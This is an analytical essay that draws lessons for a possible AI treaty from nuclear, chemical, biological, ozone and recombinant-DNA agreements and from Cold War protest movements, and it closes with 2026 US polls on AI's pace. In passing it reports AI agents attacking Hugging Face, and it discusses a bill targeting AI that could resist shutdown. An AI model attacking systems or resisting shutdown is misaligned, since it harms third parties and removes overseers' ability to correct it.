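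No set of checks would have caught every violation, but a treaty can tolerate some cheating if it is small or slow enough. Gan cites an American assessment from 1989 that divided verification into three tasks: collecting information, judging the strategic significance of any cheating, and responding in time. If the Soviet Union had hidden 60 warheads, they would have been only 1 per cent of 6,000 and would not have let it win a war. If 1,000 hidden warheads would have been dangerous and a secret factory could make 200 a year, the cheating would have taken five years to matter. An American government that found the factory after two years would still have had three years to respond.

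Bush and Gorbachev signed START on 31 July 1991, but it did not take effect until December 1994, according to the US State Department's Office of the Historian. The Soviet Union had broken up in the meantime, leaving some of its missiles in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Both sides had reached the treaty's limits by the end of 2001. *New START Verification* (Thielmann, 2010) reports high confidence in compliance throughout the treaty's 15 years.

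Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 with lower limits and a verification system that the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) calls less costly and complex. The treaty did not place permanent monitors at missile factories. The verification system broke down because of politics, not because it failed to count missiles. The two countries stopped inspections during the Covid pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023, Russia suspended its participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the limits, but neither could send inspectors to check. The treaty expired in February 2026, and its text allowed no further extension.

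### Two weapons bans, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union would not accept foreign inspectors, so the negotiators left inspection out. The United States could accept this because it had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, believing they added little to its nuclear ones. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

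Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union greatly expanded a secret weapons programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian agency. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but did not learn how large the programme was until scientists defected, starting in 1989.

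Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the United States was cheating too, and without inspections the United States could not have proved otherwise. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the treaty, partly to protect companies' confidential information.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, goes much further. Its members must destroy their chemical weapons and let international inspectors into private chemical plants. The Soviet Union dropped its opposition to compulsory inspections in 1987, but chemical companies still had trade secrets to protect. Governments tested the draft rules at working plants before they signed. In a report published by the United Nations (1989), West Germany described a trial inspection that February at a plant that made several products, including a chemical on the draft treaty's control lists.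 The trial tested whether inspectors could confirm that such a plant wasn't making weapons. Under the final treaty, a plant can cover sensitive equipment as long as it finds another way to answer the inspectors' questions.

Much of the chemical industry came to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies had helped write the inspection rules, and few made any money from chemical weapons. The treaty also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so the main American industry association warned that its members could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

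The convention now has 193 members. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last chemical weapons that any member had declared. Syria joined in 2013 but kept some of its weapons and used them, and in 2021 the other members suspended some of its rights. Members can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, but none ever has, perhaps because finding nothing would embarrass the country that asked.

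The biological and chemical weapons treaties differ in more than inspection, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Biological weapons are harder to find because a small laboratory can make them, and the Cold War had ended by the time the chemical treaty was finished. But the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a government may cheat on a huge scale when it thinks it is unlikely to be caught.

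### The Montreal Protocol and DuPont

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. European producers had resisted deep cuts, and poorer countries did not want to pay for a problem that richer ones had caused. Each country was also tempted to keep using cheap CFCs while others protected the ozone layer.

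To counter that temptation, the treaty banned members from trading CFCs, and later some products containing them, with countries outside it. Suppose staying out saves a country $100 million a year, but each member's trade ban costs it $2 million. With 20 members, the country is better off outside. Once there are more than 50, the bans cost it more than it saves, so it should join, which makes staying out more expensive for the countries that remain outside. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, together responsible for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered, had ratified it, so the first to join did not have to act alone. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a common fund.

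DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in 1975 to stop production if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. It then helped lead the industry's campaign against stricter rules, and cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits. On 4 March 1988, after governments had signed the protocol, it told three US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Less than three weeks later, after a NASA-led panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

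The timing of that last step suggests that the science mattered, but the science doesn't fully explain why DuPont supported limits in 1986, when the evidence was weaker. American companies had already lost most of the aerosol market to a US ban in 1978 and feared more rules that wouldn't apply to their foreign competitors. Substitutes would also cost several times as much as CFCs, so customers would buy them only if the law took CFCs off the market. DuPont could expect an international limit to create a market for its substitutes and hold its rivals to the same rules. CFCs also brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue.

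The Montreal Protocol has worked better than any of the weapons treaties. Every member of the UN has joined, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the substances it controls. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040. When someone began making a banned CFC again in the 2010s, researchers detected it in the atmosphere and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell. Governments signed the protocol before scientists had established that CFCs caused the hole over Antarctica. They could act without knowing exactly where the danger began, because every tonne kept out of the air helped.

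### Asilomar, where scientists stopped themselves

In July 1974, eleven American scientists published a letter asking their colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. One kind could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

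About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California the following February and replaced the moratorium with rules. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and researchers agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made rules like these a condition of its grants. It relaxed the conditions within a few years, as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

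The scientists could agree partly because few laboratories had the skills and materials for these experiments. Most relied on public grants, so the organisations that paid for the research could enforce the rules. No company was selling a product made this way yet. The full moratorium lasted only seven months, so no one could lose much by waiting. A scientist who broke it would have had trouble publishing the results. Lawyers at the conference warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents, and many scientists feared that Congress would write stricter rules if they didn't write their own.

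The Asilomar agreement had little power over governments. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was building up its biological weapons programme, which later used genetic engineering. Private companies later followed the American rules mostly by choice, since the grant conditions did not apply to them.

### How these technologies compare with AI

The entries in this table are rough judgements. Several entries for nuclear weapons and AI draw on a list of differences by Zaidi and Dafoe.

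| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | CFCs | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | One country in 1946, nine now | Any country with good laboratories | Many countries, thousands of plants | A few dozen producers | A small number of laboratories | A few leading companies, mostly in two countries |
| Private ownership | Low | Low for weapons, high for related medicine | High for the plants | High | Low | Very high |
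| Visibility | High for tests and missile silos | Very low | Medium | High, in the atmosphere | Medium, through publication | High for data centres, low for what they do |
| Scarce inputs | Plutonium and enriched uranium | Almost none | Some ingredients | Few | Skills and special enzymes | Advanced chips |
| Military value | Very high, but levels off | Seemed low in 1972 | Moderate | Almost none | Unclear | High, with no obvious limit |
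| Civilian value | Moderate | High for related medicine | High | High, but replaceable | Mostly in the future | Very high |
| Speed of change | Fast at first, then slower | Slow in 1972, fast now | Slow | Slow | Fast | Very fast |
| Agreement about the harm | High after Hiroshima | High | High | Disputed until the late 1980s | Disputed | Disputed |

AI has something in common with each case, but none involved a technology that was as valuable to both militaries and civilians and changed as quickly. AI is especially unlike the two cases where agreement came most easily. DuPont could sell its customers a substitute for CFCs, but a developer that stops improving its models has no similar replacement to offer. The biologists at Asilomar gave up a few months of research, while an AI company that paused could lose billions of dollars in sales.

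### Which lessons carry over

The two arms treaties suggest that an AI treaty should limit things inspectors can count, and that its drafters should expect developers to find ways around the limits. Data centres and chips are the closest equivalent of missile silos. Better algorithms could let a country do more with the same number of chips, much as extra warheads let countries do more with the same number of missiles under SALT. An AI treaty would therefore need a quick way to tighten its limits. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten theirs by a two-thirds vote that binds even those who voted against. The United States and China would probably not accept such a rule, but they could agree in advance on limits that fall automatically as algorithms improve.

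START's three tasks are also a useful test for any AI agreement, and collecting information may be the easiest. Baker and colleagues point out that even if inspectors could prove that a developer had used less than a certain amount of compute, someone would still have to judge whether the model was dangerous. Sixty hidden warheads mattered little against an arsenal of 6,000, but a single stolen copy of the best model could wipe out most of a country's lead. Countries would also have much less time to respond, at most 12 months in Gan's example, whereas secretly building enough missiles to matter would usually have taken years.

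An AI treaty could attract members by sharing benefits, as the nuclear and ozone agreements did. The leading countries could offer others cheap access to advanced models if they accepted inspections. But sharing a dual-use technology can also help a country develop weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI suppliers can reduce that danger by keeping the model on their own computers and providing access over the internet, which they can cut off if a customer misuses it. However, countries that depend on this access might worry that the supplier would cut them off for political reasons.

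The chemical treaty suggests that governments and AI companies could run trial inspections at working data centres before they agree on any limits. The trials would help them find out what inspectors need to see and which secrets inspectors would learn. The companies would then have a chance to correct the rules before being bound by them, as the chemical companies did. Trade restrictions might also help. If countries in an AI treaty bought services only from developers that followed it, a company that refused would lose those customers. This would put little pressure on a company whose home market was large enough to support it.

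The order of concessions in a treaty may matter as much as its final limits. If one country had to reveal all its data centres before the other gave up anything, it would face the same problem the Soviet Union faced in 1946. Both countries could instead declare a few sites on the same day, inspect each other's, and then move on to the next group.

### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Zaidi and Dafoe give a strong reason to distrust comparisons with nuclear arms control. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack, more of them add little to its security, so the superpowers could each give up thousands of warheads and still deter the other. Nobody has identified a similar point for AI, where each advance might bring more wealth, better weapons and faster research. If so, the leading country would lose something valuable by accepting any limit, and the START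 nuclear treaties would be a poor guide to what it might accept. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, which suggests that at least some official advisers see AI this way.

In 1946, nobody could be sure that the value of nuclear weapons would level off, just as nobody can be sure of it for AI now. Many American officials thought the bomb would let them dictate terms, and some called it "the winning weapon". Its value levelled off later, once each side knew that the other could retaliate. The value of AI could level off too if rivals soon copied each advance, or if they could keep a nuclear deterrent that AI couldn't defeat. A government that feared losing control of AI would also see less value in going further, because a system that nobody can control would be of no use to the country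 that built it.

This reply is reasonable, but it depends on governments coming to believe something many now doubt. It also implies that AI today is more like nuclear weapons in 1946 than in 1991, and the 1946 negotiations failed. START was signed 45 years after the Baruch Plan was proposed, and by then both countries had known for decades that neither could win a nuclear war. Governments that expect AI to surpass human experts within a few years can use START's methods, but they can't count on having decades to reach an agreement.

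## How public pressure brought governments to negotiate on nuclear arms

Two of the superpowers' nuclear agreements before START followed large public protests. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 stopped American, British and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 got rid of a whole class of missiles. Protesters had called for both results, but this alone doesn't show that the protests caused them.

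Public pressure could hurt a leader's chances in an upcoming election if they refuse to negotiate. It can change what leaders believe about the danger, or which deals they can get approved at home, and it can make a public promise politically harder to break. Scientists and activists can also carry ideas to people in the rival country who have access to its government.

### Deals that have to pass at home

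Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes international negotiation as a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other, and each also has to win over whoever could block the deal at home, such as a parliament, an army or the voters. A government's win-set is all the international deals it could get accepted at home. Dictators have win-sets too, because generals or party bosses may be able to block a deal.

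Suppose two countries are negotiating over how many inspections each may make every year. Country A's legislature would approve any number from 4 to 10, and country B's leaders any number from 0 to 6, so the two can agree on 4, 5 or 6. If a campaign in A makes legislators insist on at least 6, the only possible deal is 6, which A likes best of the three. If they insist on at least 7, no deal is possible.

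A small win-set can therefore get a negotiator better terms, but it makes failure more likely. American officials used this advantage in the Panama Canal talks by repeatedly warning Panama that 67 senators would have to approve the treaty. A leader whose public would accept almost anything is easier to pressure into concessions. Campaigners for disarmament generally widen their own country's win-set, because voters who fear having no deal will accept worse terms.

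Governments can also break a deal without meaning to, when they can't get approval for what they promised. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, and calls deliberate cheating voluntary defection. In 1996, President Clinton signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it three years later. A rival may find it hard to tell involuntary defection from cheating, since a government that has changed its mind can blame its parliament.

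Foreign pressure works best when somebody inside the government already wants the same thing. At the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let oil prices rise to world levels. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already favoured what other governments were demanding, and used the summit to win the argument at home. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted reluctant about a policy he privately supported.

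### Promises that voters might enforce

A leader who breaks a public promise may lose support at home, a loss known as an audience cost. For example, a leader might gain 10 by secretly breaking an arms limit but lose 30 in public support if voters found out. If voters have an even chance of finding out, the expected loss is 15, so the leader does better to keep the promise. If the chance is one in five, the expected loss is only 6, and the leader does better to cheat. Audience costs can't replace verification, because voters won't punish cheating they don't know about.

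Fearon argued in 1994 that democracies can make more believable threats and promises because their leaders risk more by backing down. The political scientist Michael Tomz tested part of this in survey experiments published in 2007. Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who stayed out of the dispute. But real leaders can keep their promises vague, and voters may forgive a broken promise if things turn out well.

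The Bonn deal also shows that the penalty for breaking a promise need not come from voters. West Germany and Japan carried out their parts more than six months before President Carter acted on oil prices. He could have kept the benefits and done nothing, but even opponents of higher prices in his administration took the promise seriously. American voters would hardly have punished him for keeping petrol cheap, so he was probably more worried about his reputation with other governments.

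### Where protest has the most influence

Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist who campaigned against the nuclear arms race as a student, later studied how such protests affected American policy. In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) concludes that protests matter most at the beginning and end of negotiations.

Before serious arms talks begin, protesters can force a reluctant government to negotiate, or push one proposal ahead of others. President Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas until protests at home and abroad led his administration to prioritize a test ban. Once serious talks begin, protesters have little influence over the details. If the negotiators reach a treaty, campaigners can help a president get it through the Senate.

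Knopf thinks campaigners influence governments partly through leaders' fear of losing votes, but also by forming alliances with members of Congress, helping sympathetic officials win internal arguments, and supplying research that governments lack. Campaigners may also make leaders learn more about the danger, since officials preparing for talks must read and think about it. Knopf offers this idea as speculation, whereas his findings on protest rest on detailed case studies. He also distinguishes learning the facts, such as what a nuclear explosion does to a city, from deciding what to do about them, since the same facts may lead one leader to conclude that nobody should have nuclear weapons and another that their country should have the most.

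### Fallout and the Partial Test Ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had expected. Its radioactive dust, or fallout, reached people on nearby islands and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for a test ban from more than 9,000 scientists.

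Parents had particular reason to worry about fallout because it contained strontium-90. This radioactive substance behaves chemically like calcium, so children who drank contaminated milk absorbed it into their bones and teeth. In December 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began collecting baby teeth to measure it. The first results came out in 1961, while governments were still negotiating. The project eventually gathered about 300,000 teeth and found that children born in 1963 had around 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. The measurements gave parents direct evidence that fallout from distant explosions was reaching their own families, though they didn't prove that any child had fallen ill.

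The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests in March 1958. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that about 170 monitoring stations on land, plus some ships, could police a ban on all but the smallest tests. The United States stopped testing at the end of October, when talks on a test ban opened in Geneva. Public opinion didn't prevent the Soviet Union from resuming tests during the Berlin crisis of 1961, or the United States from following two weeks later. Both governments became much keener on a treaty after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which had brought them close to nuclear war.

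They still disagreed about underground tests, which could look like earthquakes on a distant seismometer. The United States wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders feared that the inspectors would be spies. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, say that American opponents of a ban exaggerated how easily the Soviet Union could cheat. These opponents claimed that testing in a huge cavern would make the signal 300 times weaker. If so, a 30-kiloton bomb, about twice as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, would look like a 0.1-kiloton one.

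By early 1963 the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. Khrushchev complained to Norman Cousins, an American editor and disarmament campaigner who carried messages between him and President Kennedy. He said he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three because he believed the Americans would settle for that, and their higher demand had made him look foolish. Kennedy had to satisfy the Senate, where many members thought even seven was too few. If neither leader could have accepted a number in between, their win-sets (the agreements each could get approved at home) didn't overlap.

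They avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. The treaty they agreed in the summer of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each country could detect cheating without sending inspectors. With Kennedy's support, Cousins helped organise a public campaign for ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19.

Protest probably explains why governments were negotiating about a test ban rather than some other limit on weapons. It explains less about why they agreed in 1963 and not in 1958 or 1961. The 1963 treaty removed the part of the danger that the public could most easily see. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, all of them underground, while the movement lost much of its support. An AI agreement that prevented only visible accidents could similarly leave companies free to build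 more dangerous systems with fewer people objecting.

### The freeze campaign

Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, learned about the dispute over inspections while working as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. According to *Calling to Halt*, a history of the movement she later inspired, she wondered, "Why not compromise on five?" In 1980 she wrote a proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons at the same time. She thought governments could use their existing methods to check a complete halt more easily than the complicated limits negotiated under SALT.

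Forsberg wanted the movement to be "very middle class". Organisers collected signatures outside supermarkets and put the freeze proposal to town meetings, and 159 of Vermont's 180 towns had endorsed it by the spring of 1982. On 12 June, between 750,000 and a million people marched to a rally in New York's Central Park. Later that year voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums, by about 60 per cent to 40.

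Many voters supported a nuclear freeze only if it would not leave the Soviet Union ahead. One poll found 72 per cent in favour of a freeze, but about as many opposed one that would lock in a Soviet advantage. President Reagan could therefore oppose the freeze by claiming that the Soviets were ahead, without arguing for an endless arms race.

Even so, the movement worried the White House. *The SDI* (Santese, 2023) uses archive documents to show that in the spring of 1982 the White House formed a group of officials from several departments to win back public opinion. The group wanted Reagan to show that he feared nuclear war as much as the protesters did. That April he said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", the sentence that Trump, Xi and Putin reaffirmed in 2026. On 9 May he proposed the talks that eventually led to START. He had wanted to complete his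 military build-up first, but Santese believes public pressure partly forced him to make the offer early.

In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. In May 1983, after Democrats had gained seats, it passed another by 278 to 149. *Peace Movements and Policy* (Cortright, 2024), written by one of the movement's leaders, describes how amendments lengthened the text from 16 lines to 152. The final version was so unclear that members who disagreed about a freeze could all support it. The resolution wasn't binding, and the Senate rejected it.

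Campaigners had more effect when they tried to cut the budget for particular weapons. The original MX plan called for 200 missiles with ten warheads each. Years of lobbying helped persuade Congress to stop at 50, which meant 1,500 fewer warheads. In 1983 some members of Congress offered to vote for the missile if the administration became more flexible in arms talks. Disarmament groups disliked this bargain, but Reagan needed the votes. Cortright says that by the end of the year the administration had to accept a new approach to the negotiations.

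### Missiles in Europe

Meanwhile, a larger movement was growing in Europe. In December 1979, NATO had decided to deploy 572 American missiles there from 1983 in response to new Soviet SS-20 missiles, and had offered to negotiate limits in the meantime. In 1981 and 1982, hundreds of thousands of people protested in cities including Bonn, London, Rome and Amsterdam. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew from 9,000 members in 1980 to more than 100,000 in 1985.

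American and Soviet negotiators began formal talks on these missiles in November 1981. According to an activist's account in The Nation, Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, told Catholic bishops that serious negotiation would have to wait until the United States had rearmed, which he expected to take eight years. Weinberger acknowledged in his memoir that demonstrations had put pressure on NATO ministers to start talks.

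Just before the talks opened, Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own. Protesters had been carrying banners against both countries' missiles, and an official told Mary Kaldor, a scholar and campaigner, "We got the idea from your banners." This looks like an exception to Knopf's conclusion that protesters have little influence over terms. But the administration also expected the Soviet Union to refuse, which would make Reagan look like the one who wanted peace.

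The Soviets did refuse. In 1983, voters in West Germany and Britain elected governments that supported the American missiles. When the first missiles arrived that November, the Soviet negotiators walked out. Four years after NATO's decision, protesters had neither stopped the deployment nor got an agreement.

### How Reagan took over part of the movement's appeal

On 23 March 1983, a week after the House began debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. He had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" two weeks earlier, but in this speech he invited scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" and spoke of eventually eliminating them. People who feared nuclear war could now support the president without supporting a freeze.

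Santese thinks Reagan aimed the speech partly at the movement's supporters. The timing and his officials' earlier advice fit this view, but they are circumstantial evidence. Reagan had been interested in missile defence for years, and the announcement surprised some of his staff.

Whatever Reagan's motives for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), campaigners struggled to respond to it. They could point to a missile or a base, but SDI was only a research project, and the argument over whether it would work was too technical for a mass protest. Gallup last asked the public about the nuclear freeze in September 1984 and then asked about SDI instead.

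That November Reagan won 49 states and 59 per cent of the vote against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. Polls had put support for the freeze at about 70 per cent. If those polls reflected voters' views, at least 29 per cent of voters favoured the freeze and still voted for Reagan. The freeze was popular, but it mattered less to people than their other reasons for choosing a president. Cortright thinks Reagan won partly by presenting himself as a man of peace. If he is right, the movement changed what a successful candidate had to say, even though Mondale lost.

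### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

Scientists had also been working directly with colleagues in the rival country since the 1950s. *The emergence of cooperation* (2009) credits an American community of experts with a key role in spreading the idea of arms control abroad.

In the 1980s the most useful contact was Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985 and stopped Soviet nuclear tests that August, but Reagan would not stop American tests. In May 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed that private scientists monitor both countries' test sites. Velikhov got his government's approval over a weekend. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their equipment on 9 July and set up three stations around the main Soviet test site.

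Their instruments recorded higher frequencies than seismologists normally use to study earthquakes, because small explosions are easier to recognise at those frequencies. Von Hippel and colleagues give the example of a 1979 recording from Norway. At low frequencies it shows a distant earthquake, but at higher ones a half-kiloton nuclear test in Kazakhstan stands out.

The stations made it harder to argue that the Soviet Union would never allow monitoring on its territory, but better verification couldn't produce a test ban while the president wanted to keep testing. In August 1986 the House voted 234 to 155 to stop funding tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union also refrained from them. The Senate did not agree to a halt until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and President Bush reluctantly signed it into law.

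In 1989 Velikhov arranged another demonstration, on a Soviet warship in the Black Sea. A detector on a helicopter picked up radiation from a nuclear warhead 70 metres away, although American negotiators had said that nobody could tell nuclear cruise missiles from ordinary ones without intrusive inspections. Like the seismologists, AI researchers would need permission to run similar trials on chips. Von Hippel and colleagues acknowledge that the current governments in Beijing, Moscow and Washington have not welcomed ideas from independent scientists.

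### Other explanations for the INF Treaty

The talks on European missiles got nowhere until Gorbachev came to power, wanting to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, he accepted the zero option for Europe, but only as part of a package that would also restrict SDI. He dropped that condition in February 1987, about two weeks after the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov recommended doing so at a Moscow forum that Western scientists attended, so contacts between scientists may have helped here too. The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed that December eliminated 2,692 missiles, more than two thirds of them Soviet.

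Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons also mattered. In October 1983 he wrote in his diary that *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war, had left him "greatly depressed". He might have sought an agreement even without protests. But Knopf sees some evidence that the freeze movement helped bring out these feelings, so Reagan's convictions and public pressure may not be entirely separate causes.

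Supporters of Reagan's military build-up say that it forced the Soviet Union to bargain. The argument is strong for the missiles in Europe, because the Soviet Union would have had little reason to give up its SS-20s if protesters had stopped NATO from deploying any missiles. It is weaker for SDI, because Soviet scientists advised their government to counter SDI with cheap countermeasures, and the dispute over the program delayed the treaty.

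Cortright claims the treaty as a victory for the peace movement, since it removed the missiles that protesters had wanted gone. The protesters deserve some of the credit, because they helped make this "zero option" the official American position. Several prominent Americans disliked it. Alexander Haig, then secretary of state, said in 1981 that the United States wouldn't want a zero option even if it could have one. Officials had expected the proposal to fail, but Reagan had offered it in public for years and would have found it embarrassing to refuse when Gorbachev said yes.

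### Separating cause from coincidence

When nuclear war seems likely, people protest and leaders have more reason to negotiate. Suppose that tense and calm years are equally common, and that people protest in 80 per cent of tense years and 10 per cent of calm ones. Suppose also that talks begin in 50 per cent of tense years and 10 per cent of calm ones, whether or not anyone protests. Talks would then begin in about 46 per cent of years with protests and 17 per cent of years without them, even though the protests had no effect.

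In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) tested several possible causes together statistically and found that protest was a significant source of American decisions to seek talks on strategic weapons. This is better evidence than a simple comparison, but the Cold War had only a few waves of protest and a few rounds of talks, so the result could depend heavily on one or two of them.

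Reagan softened his language and proposed strategic arms talks almost three years before Gorbachev took power, so Gorbachev can't have caused either change. Protest can't be the only reason for the talks of 1981, because NATO had offered to negotiate over the missiles in Europe in 1979, before the biggest protests, and American and Soviet officials had held preliminary talks in 1980. But protest may explain why the new Reagan administration, which distrusted arms control, resumed the talks within a year of taking office.

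Records of what officials said to one another are the most direct evidence of the freeze movement's influence. Santese's documents show the White House planning speeches and proposals in response to the movement, which is hard to explain if it had no influence. They are evidence that protest affected when Reagan offered to talk and what he said in public, but much weaker evidence that it led him to sign a treaty five years later.

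### How pressure can backfire

Public pressure may constrain only governments whose people are free to protest. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) finds that disarmament campaigns are much more likely to affect democracies than dictatorships. When a group of Muscovites started an independent peace movement in 1982, the Soviet authorities put one of its founders in a psychiatric hospital.

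This imbalance can also make the other side less willing to compromise. Suppose that keeping the SS-20s was worth 10 to the Soviet Union and preventing the American deployment was worth 15. If the Americans were certain to deploy without a deal, the Soviet Union would do better to accept the zero option, which was worth 15, than to keep its missiles, which were worth 10. But if it thought the chance that Western protesters would stop the deployment was more than one in three, it would do better to keep its missiles and wait. Forsberg's campaign reduced this problem by demanding that both countries stop. A campaign to slow AI would face the same problem, since Americans can put more pressure on Washington than Chinese citizens can put on Beijing.

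Public pressure can also reward gestures. Politicians can sometimes calm the public without reducing the danger, especially when voters can't easily judge the details. The 1983 House resolution let members tell voters they had supported a freeze, although it didn't stop any weapons.

Publicity can shrink the win-set, the range of agreements a government could get accepted at home, by making compromise look like surrender. Before the Falklands War of 1982, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements over the islands, but one government or the other rejected each for domestic reasons. Supporters of arms control can cause the same problem if they attack every partial agreement as a betrayal.

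Nationalists can punish leaders who compromise. In 1930 the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, accepted limits on his country's warships over the objections of naval leaders. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year. Fear of a rival's weapons can also lead voters to demand more weapons. In 1960 Kennedy campaigned for president on closing a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. The United States was well ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles over the next seven years.

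## Public opinion and advocacy on AI

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but very few chose a candidate mainly for that reason. The nuclear freeze campaign had the same problem in 1984. Leaders give way to public pressure when they expect to lose something by resisting it, so the weight people give to AI matters as well as the number who worry about it.

### What Americans say about the pace

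*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls. In these polls, 55 to 77 per cent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Poll in 2026 | Sample | Question, shortened | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
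| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | 43% slow down, 12% stop |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should US companies stop or slow work on powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, keep the current pace, or go faster? | 47% slow down, 30% stop |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
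| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

Polls by CBS News and Quinnipiac, taken about a week apart, differed by 22 points, more than sampling error can explain. Quinnipiac's question gave people a reason to wait and implied that the wait would end once someone had evaluated the systems, while CBS News's question did neither. The pollsters also reached people in different ways, so wording may not account for the whole gap.

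Americans were already worried about AI before the incidents of 2026. Fox News recorded its figure of 59 per cent about six months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Most later figures are higher, but the poll questions differ too much to show how far the incidents raised concern.

Majorities also favour restraint when pollsters ask about specific measures. In late September the communications firm Bryson Gillette asked 1,000 registered voters about superintelligent AI, which it defined as smarter than humans at nearly everything. Fifty-eight per cent opposed companies building it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

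Support was higher for a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced at the start of September. It would permanently ban AI that could surpass human thinking and resist attempts to shut it down. It would also halt advanced AI development until a new federal body existed to set safety rules. In a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, 68 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it, Common Dreams reported. Even among Republicans, 63 per cent were in favour. A single poll can't show how many voters would still support the bill after months of advertising against it.

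### When falling behind is part of the question

From 13 to 15 September, the London polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States for Politico. In each country, between 45 and 51 per cent agreed that AI was already advanced enough and that developers should pause. Between 31 and 40 per cent preferred that development continue for its benefits, according to Irtafax. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) gives the American figures as 48 and 31 per cent.

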